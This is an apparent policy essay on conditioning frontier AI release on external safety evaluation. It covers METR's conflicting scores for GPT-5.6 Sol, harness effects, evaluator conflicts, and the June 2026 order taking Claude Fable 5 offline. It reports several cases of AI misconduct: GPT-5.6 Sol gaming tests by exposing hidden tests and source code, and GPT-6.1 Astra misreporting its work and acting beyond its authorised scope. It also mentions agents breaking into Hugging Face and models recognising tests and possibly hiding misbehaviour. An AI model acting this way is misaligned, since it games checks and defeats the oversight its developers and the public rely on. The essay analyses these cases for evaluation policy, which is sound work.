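# Making AI release depend on outside safety evaluation before a standard exists

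## What it means to make release depend on an outside evaluation

A release condition is a rule that a developer may not release a system, or keep it available, unless somebody has first done or shown something. Such rules are familiar in other industries. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that drug companies in the United States must run clinical trials under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration established. Governments have only recently begun to impose or propose release conditions for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These conditions control market access, the legal permission to offer a model to users in a jurisdiction. They usually involve an external evaluator, a government body or private organisation other than the developer that tests the system or reviews the developer's safety evidence.

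These evaluations have no agreed standard. A full standard would have three parts: a metric, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses; a threshold, which is the score a model needs for release; and a test procedure. Some laws replace all three with a requirement stated in words, such as "adequate protection".

### The present default

In the United States, developers still generally decide whether to release a model. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests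 AI models, also works through voluntary agreements. Several bills in Congress would make evaluation mandatory, but none had become law by late November, according to *United States*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The government has overridden a developer at least once, when it ordered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026.

GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of the default. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but announced on September 28 that it would not. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, gives two reasons, both from OpenAI's internal testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had and had not done, and it was worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and at times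 used external tools even where that might be unsafe. However, it finished more difficult tasks without human help and was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for giving up when a task runs into difficulty. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope, and told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

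OpenAI had set that bar itself, and Jain's statement gave no figure for it. Seven weeks later, on November 17, the company released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's own safety report, which thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes at length, rates the new model about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. That fault is close to the dishonesty for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have been right both to shelve that model and to release this one, since a small enough increase in omissions could still meet the bar, but people outside the company can't tell without knowing where the bar is.

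OpenAI has made some of its limits public. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, as paraphrased in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The written limit was still not easy to apply. In August, after internal evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, the company said only that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It treated the doubt as a reason to test more and to pause internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. It later placed the model at Critical, a level that triggers safeguards but does not prevent release, and released it with the most powerful cyber functions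 limited to a small group of trusted testers.

Days before OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work, its main rival, Anthropic, insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Hatheway objects to this reliance on the discretion of a few executives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the companies should manage any safety risks themselves. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra gives his view some support, because no law forced the company to give up a launch on the eve of its annual developer conference. But this was one decision by one company, made under heavy scrutiny after its agents had broken into another firm, Hugging Face, during a test, so it is weak evidence of how other companies will decide.

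### Five forms of release condition

Release conditions differ in how much of the decision they take away from the developer. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What must happen before release | Can a model with bad results still go out? | What the rule must fix in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | An external evaluator examines the system | Yes | Who may evaluate, and what counts as an evaluation |
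| Disclosure | The developer or evaluator makes the results known | Yes | What to disclose, and to whom |
| Response | The developer answers the findings | Yes, after an adequate answer | What counts as an answer |
| Threshold | The system reaches the pass mark | No | A metric, a number and a test procedure |
| Safety case | The developer persuades a regulator that the system is safe enough | Only if the regulator accepts the argument | A verbal test and a competent reviewer |

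If developers are only required to undergo evaluation, they still decide whether to release the model. In May 2026 the White House was considering a review by national security officials that would not necessarily block a model, and Hatheway replied that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Even a requirement to undergo evaluation needs definitions, which California is still working out. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise in November 2026 on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

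Disclosure relies on others, such as customers, journalists or prosecutors, to act on what they learn. American states have mostly chosen disclosure. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state has also set up its own testing programme, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the programme's researchers can study only what companies make public.

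A duty to respond to the findings goes further, and a recent voluntary case suggests what it could achieve. SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. OpenAI protects the model against biological misuse with both refusals trained into the model and separate classifiers. With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a SecureBio test on evading screening. After SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) adds that variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the update improved a backup safeguard. OpenAI received the final report on November 13, four days before release.

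The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would require this kind of exchange. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release, and could generally deploy it only if they carried out the agency's recommendations. This would not require a pass mark, because the recommendations would be specific to each model.

A law could instead set a threshold, such as allowing a model's release only if it refuses at least 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. A developer would know in advance what it had to achieve, and a court could check whether officials had treated two companies alike. But a developer can train a model to pass the known test while it stays dangerous in ways the test misses. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, raises a related worry about legal requirements in general,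 that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law.

With a safety case, the developer has to make the argument. It submits a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and a reviewer judges it. For a coding model the argument might run that the model failed at serious attacks in testing, that filters would stop most attempts if the tests had understated its ability, and that monitoring would catch the rest. The reviewer can attack any step. OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra would count against the first, since a model that knows it is under test may behave differently in use. Under a pure threshold rule such a doubt has no effect on a model that has passed. In a safety case it counts against release until the developer resolves it. (Regulators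 can also use safety cases to arrive at a first standard.)

The ranking is rough, since a low pass mark can be less strict than an agency that insists on every recommendation. For a government without a standard, the last column of the table matters more than the ranking. Only the threshold form needs a number in advance, so the lack of an agreed number is not a reason to reject the other four.

### Three ways in which a standard can be missing

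People who call AI safety standards undefined may mean different things, which have different remedies. Sometimes they mean that evaluators have not agreed on a metric. For example, thezvi read OpenAI's own biology test results for GPT-6.2 Astra as showing very little progress since GPT-6 Astra. In their biology tests, Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, and SecureBio found some gains and some regressions. A regulator would have had to decide which of these measurements to believe before choosing a pass mark.

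In other cases a metric exists, but nobody has attached a threshold to it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, and GPT-6.2 Astra captured the administrator's encrypted password in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report in the Guardian. The measurement is clear but limited, because AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, on a network without a security team watching for attacks. Nobody has set a success rate, time or cost at which a model should stay off the market. OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier.

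Some proposals do the reverse and set an exact threshold without an agreed procedure for testing against it. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No laboratory test produces a damage estimate in dollars, so somebody would have to decide how to convert a score on a simulated network into a forecast of real-world losses.

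### Two errors and who pays for them

Any release condition can wrongly clear an unsafe system or wrongly block a safe one. Releasing an unsafe system mostly harms third parties, such as the customers of a bank that an attacker breaks into with the system's help. Blocking a safe system loses the developer sales, and also harms its customers and anyone the system would have protected.

Restrictions on a released model can have a similar drawback on a smaller scale. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cybersecurity help in GPT-6.2 Astra and acknowledged that this restricts some legitimate research into vulnerabilities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Those affected include people who look for flaws to fix them.

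A little arithmetic shows how the two errors trade off. Let *p* be the probability that a model is unsafe, *H* the harm if an unsafe model goes out, and *B* the benefit that the public loses if a safe one stays in. Clearing the model has an expected cost of *pH*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, a regulator should block release at any probability of harm above 1%. If the two are equal, it should block only above 50%. Nobody has reliable estimates of the probability or size of the harm from a frontier model, so a regulator cannot decide by formula alone. The formula does help explain why developers and officials disagree. A developer collects much of the benefit as revenue and may bear only a fraction of the harm, so it will accept a higher probability of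 harm than the public should. An official who would take the blame for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product has the opposite bias.

The design of the condition can make it more likely that an unsafe model is cleared or that a safe one is held back. Private evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose models they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's evaluator laws, says they have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This puts pressure on evaluators to clear unsafe models, which Anthropic and others have endorsed pooled funding to weaken. Deadlines also matter. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and would let the developer deploy if the government did not finish in time. A safe model would be delayed by at most two months, but an unsafe one could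 be released because an agency was short of staff.

### Approval before release, or liability and recall after it

A government can instead leave release unrestricted and act after something goes wrong. People who suffer harm can sue the developer, and in October 2026 a House Democrat circulated draft legislation to make such suits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability has an advantage where no standard exists, because a court judges an actual event on its facts and nobody has to set a pass mark beforehand. Safe products reach the market without delay, and a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test.

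The approach works less well as the possible harm grows. A developer cannot pay out more than it has, compensation does not bring back the dead, and a victim may be unable to show which model an anonymous attacker used. Recall, the other remedy after release, depends on how the developer distributes the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, giving this reason for delaying an open model in 2025: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The case for approval in advance is therefore strongest for open-weight models and for harms too large to compensate.

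Requiring approval before release does not address harm during development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running an internal test, and many of the publicly known incidents involved OpenAI models that the company never meant to release. A condition on market access would not have covered these cases. OpenAI has since added a check before internal use, which it describes in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra as a "blocking alignment evaluation process", but OpenAI sets this condition for itself too.

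If a government requires approval before release, much depends on whether the requirement is lawful and workable, whether officials apply it evenly to every developer, and how they write and later change the standard. Nine cases bear on these questions, six from AI and three from the regulation of drugs, medical devices and aircraft.

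## One model, three scores: what the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows about measurement

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, tried to measure the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI released in stages. METR scored the same test runs in three ways and got time horizons of 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It introduced the time horizon metric in 2025 and publishes the method and data, so neither a missing metric nor a secret method explains the disagreement.

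### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. For example, a person needs about three seconds to pick which of four files is a shell script, 56 minutes to write a program that converts data between two formats by working out the rules from examples, and eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies. METR timed paid professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable human time.

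The model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best match the results. The time horizon is *h*, the task length at which *p* is one half, and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the model should complete 80% of three-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks.

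A 50% horizon gives little information about reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks to measure one.

### The three results and an invented threshold

METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a later version of the suite, with 228 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's interim submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests for its final answer. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

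METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the attempts, it lost all its data on several long tasks, and the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. (The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.) Counting the attempts as successes took the estimate beyond 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

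The two higher figures extrapolate far beyond the test, because no task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Suppose a law allowed a model's release only if its 50% time horizon was below 24 hours. No government has set such a threshold, but the example shows how much a release decision could depend on the scoring rule.

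| How the evaluator counts cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | If the estimate must be below 24 hours | If the whole interval must be below 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Release | Block |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Block | Block |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported | Block | Block |

If the law uses only the estimate, the scoring rule alone determines whether OpenAI may sell the model. Legislators would also have to decide how to treat uncertainty. If they required the whole interval to lie below 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail under every scoring rule. If they blocked a model only when the whole interval lay above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass even with the cheating runs discarded.

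The right way to count cheating depends on the danger the law addresses. If legislators worry that a model could automate AI research, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, since copying a hidden answer shows little ability to do research. If they worry about models that break through restrictions, cheating is evidence of the dangerous ability. Counting cheating as failure also lowers a model's measured time horizon, so a model that cheats more would more easily stay below a legal threshold, and its developer would have less reason to correct the fault. METR believes that its own prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the evaluator can influence the score.

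METR still judged the model's risk. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It therefore did not believe the model had reached the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This may well be sound expert judgement, but it relied partly on the developer's figures, and a court could not check it against a pass mark.

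### How much a score moves without cheating

METR's estimates can change considerably even when nobody disputes which attempts succeeded. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

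In March, METR (2026) examined how its modelling choices affect the results, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example. The model had a horizon of about 12 hours on the whole suite but only about 7 hours on the tasks that METR keeps private. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspected that the gap came from a few tasks with a large influence on the estimate. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. Under the invented law, a developer could therefore bring a model closer to passing by making it better at easy tasks.

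METR found that its estimates mostly stay within the published confidence intervals when it makes reasonable changes to the model. But those intervals are very wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the one for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer results on November 20. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Longer, harder tasks should help by extending the range of ability the test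 can measure, but evaluators still have to decide how to count cheating.

### One model under two harnesses

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that gives it the task, manages its memory and carries out its actions. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best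 result in the Standard harness. Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The company argues that customers use the model with these features on. ARC Prize defends a common harness as the fairest way to compare models, and now publishes both kinds of result.

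OpenAI's argument is the stronger one for a release condition, because the public will use the model with the better harness. OpenAI wanted a high score on a test of general ability and looked for settings that produced it, but a developer would have a reason to leave such settings off in a test of dangerous capabilities, where a high score could block a launch. A law would therefore need to specify the harness or let the evaluator build the strongest one it can.

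Harnesses do not always affect scores this much. When METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source system from AISI, the estimates for the five models it compared stayed within the earlier confidence intervals, although two of them, GPT-4o and o3, had done significantly better with the old software.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way in both. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors at AISI, gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The paper also reviews evidence from 2025. Needham and colleagues found the same ability in nine leading models, and Anthropic reported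 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more often mentioned being tested as its training went on.

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, deliberately do worse on a task, or misbehave because it infers that actions in a simulation have no consequences. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for this by adding a fixed safety margin. However, Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted and act on it. In other experiments in their review, changing a model's internal signals of test awareness also changed its safety-related behaviour, which suggests that the ability matters.

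NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

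METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct. OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of cheating and concealment, so METR thought the company would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This inference is fairly weak, since a model that hides its intentions well is harder to catch than one that cheats openly. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator that set a maximum cheating rate would face the same problem, because a model could pass by becoming honest or by becoming better at hiding. METR says a traditional pre-release test cannot settle the question, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

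### From test results to real use

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check the answers. Most jobs are less tidy and depend on knowledge of earlier work. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of that knowledge on repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If that ratio held generally, a task rated at 24 hours would take an experienced insider about one to five hours.

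Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He relies on data about work inside OpenAI and Google, where models manage much shorter tasks than METR's trend predicts. He has little comparable data from Anthropic. METR's November results partly support him. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

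A model that does poorly at office work can still be dangerous. Someone who uses a model to break into a computer system can see at once whether it worked, so hacking may resemble METR's tidy tasks more than ordinary research does. A time horizon in hours could then overstate how useful a model is to a research department but be about right for a criminal.

Evaluators are cautious about generalizing from their results. Mallen told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, said that accuracy falls as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents, because each step adds sources of variation. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports that evaluators in one discussion noted that tests, such as public benchmarks, do not always measure risk.

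### Evaluators who depend on developers

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says both sides informally understood the review to cover confidential information, and the review changed none of METR's conclusions. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The published report includes the record cheating rate, which suggests OpenAI did not use the review to suppress bad news in this case.

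Evaluators' dependence on AI companies goes beyond contracts. NPR reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares such arrangements to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

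Developers also control how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only legal mandates would change this.

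Evaluators have tried to set common terms through the AI Evaluator Forum, which the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* dates the Forum's first standard, AEF-1, to December 4, 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for disclosing conflicts of interest. It also states that an evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times as long as SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

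On September 18, 2026, the Forum published an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, which more than 200 people have signed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five demands:

- Evaluators should be independent, with no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company should embed several evaluators with different expertise.
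- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings after a short process of redaction.
- Companies should not be able to retaliate against them through lawsuits or loss of funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work.

Accenture's arrangement seems to conflict with the demand for independence. OpenAI's right to approve METR's whole report would also exceed the letter's limits on redaction, although METR was not an embedded evaluator in that case.

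Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1 as too weak. Its checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left such a job or have an offer of one. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer to the employment question was "No". Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, but a less open evaluator could have completed the same checklist without mentioning the conflict. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces staff and funding ties between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities in the effective altruism movement. Some overlap is hard to avoid. Robin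 Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

### What an evaluation can establish without a reliable score

These problems matter more when a score is supposed to show that a model is safe than when an evaluator finds a specific fault. If a model helps with a dangerous request in a test, it is capable of doing so, whichever harness was used and whether or not it recognised the test. A clean result is weaker evidence, because a different harness or a better prompt might have exposed a fault.

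Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can be part of a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before release. SecureBio's exchange with OpenAI over GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals followed this pattern. But the retest covered the same task, so it is better evidence that OpenAI fixed this fault than that it fixed similar ones elsewhere.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is a finding of the same kind. METR could not settle on a number of hours for the model's ability, but it could describe what the model did and compare its rate of cheating with that of other models. Under a duty to respond to findings, a regulator could have asked OpenAI to explain or reduce the cheating without choosing among 11, 71 and 270 hours.

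### Which part of the standard is missing

The disputes over cheating and harnesses arise because there is no agreed test procedure. A government could settle both by regulation, for example by requiring evaluators to count cheating as failure, report its rate separately and use the strongest available harness. The rules would be partly arbitrary, but they would be the same for every developer. An international network of official evaluators has taken up questions including model settings and scoring criteria, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Test recognition is also a problem of procedure, but regulation alone cannot solve it because evaluators would first need tests that models cannot tell from real use.

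No metric connects test results to real use. Hours of tidy software work do not measure harm, however precise the timing. There is also no agreed threshold in hours for OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, so METR would have needed judgement even if 11.3 hours had been a robust result.

Evaluators' conflicts of interest are a separate problem that would remain even under a complete standard. They do more damage while the standard is incomplete, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back can choose the scoring rule that lets the model pass.

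## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted a frontier model because of a test result, although it had published no standard for judging such results. Anthropic had just released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic then shut down both models for everyone.

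### From launch to return

| Date (2026) | Event | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | Worldwide | Selected partners |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence for any foreign national's access | None | None |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts named organisations for Mythos 5 | None | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
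| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls | None until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Worldwide | Approved US organisations |

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), the company took the models offline for everyone. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought this was the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

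Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies.

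The government kept some control over Mythos 5 even after it withdrew the legal requirement. On June 30 Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on access for its other partners, at home and abroad. In July the model remained limited to approved US institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The same article quotes President Macron of France, who warned at the G7 summit in June that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, that would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it.

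### How a letter to one company works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, normally publishes lists of the goods and technology that need a licence. But it can also privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. BIS has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

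Anthropic could apply for individual licences through an online portal. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, and the requirement lasted until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the two legal provisions that Commerce cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the bureau require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that somebody will divert an item to military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Neither provision required officials to name a metric or a pass mark, because they only had to judge that the risk was unacceptable. They also did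 not have to tell Anthropic much about their reasons, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that its letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so BIS could impose the licence requirement on Anthropic with fewer checks than it would need to process an application.

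### Whether using a model is an export

The legal difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model; they send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things Commerce might have meant to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

Export law fits the model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and not its customers. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

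The order's legal basis could also be the models' outputs. The export regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might cover an answer that helps somebody build a hacking tool. The problem with this theory, according to Harvard Law Review, is that the letter named the two models but not individual outputs or the controlled items those outputs would help build.

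In practice, the order restricted access to the model. Under the export regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a prompt releases the model. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

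Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the rule on deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make giving access to a model a release.

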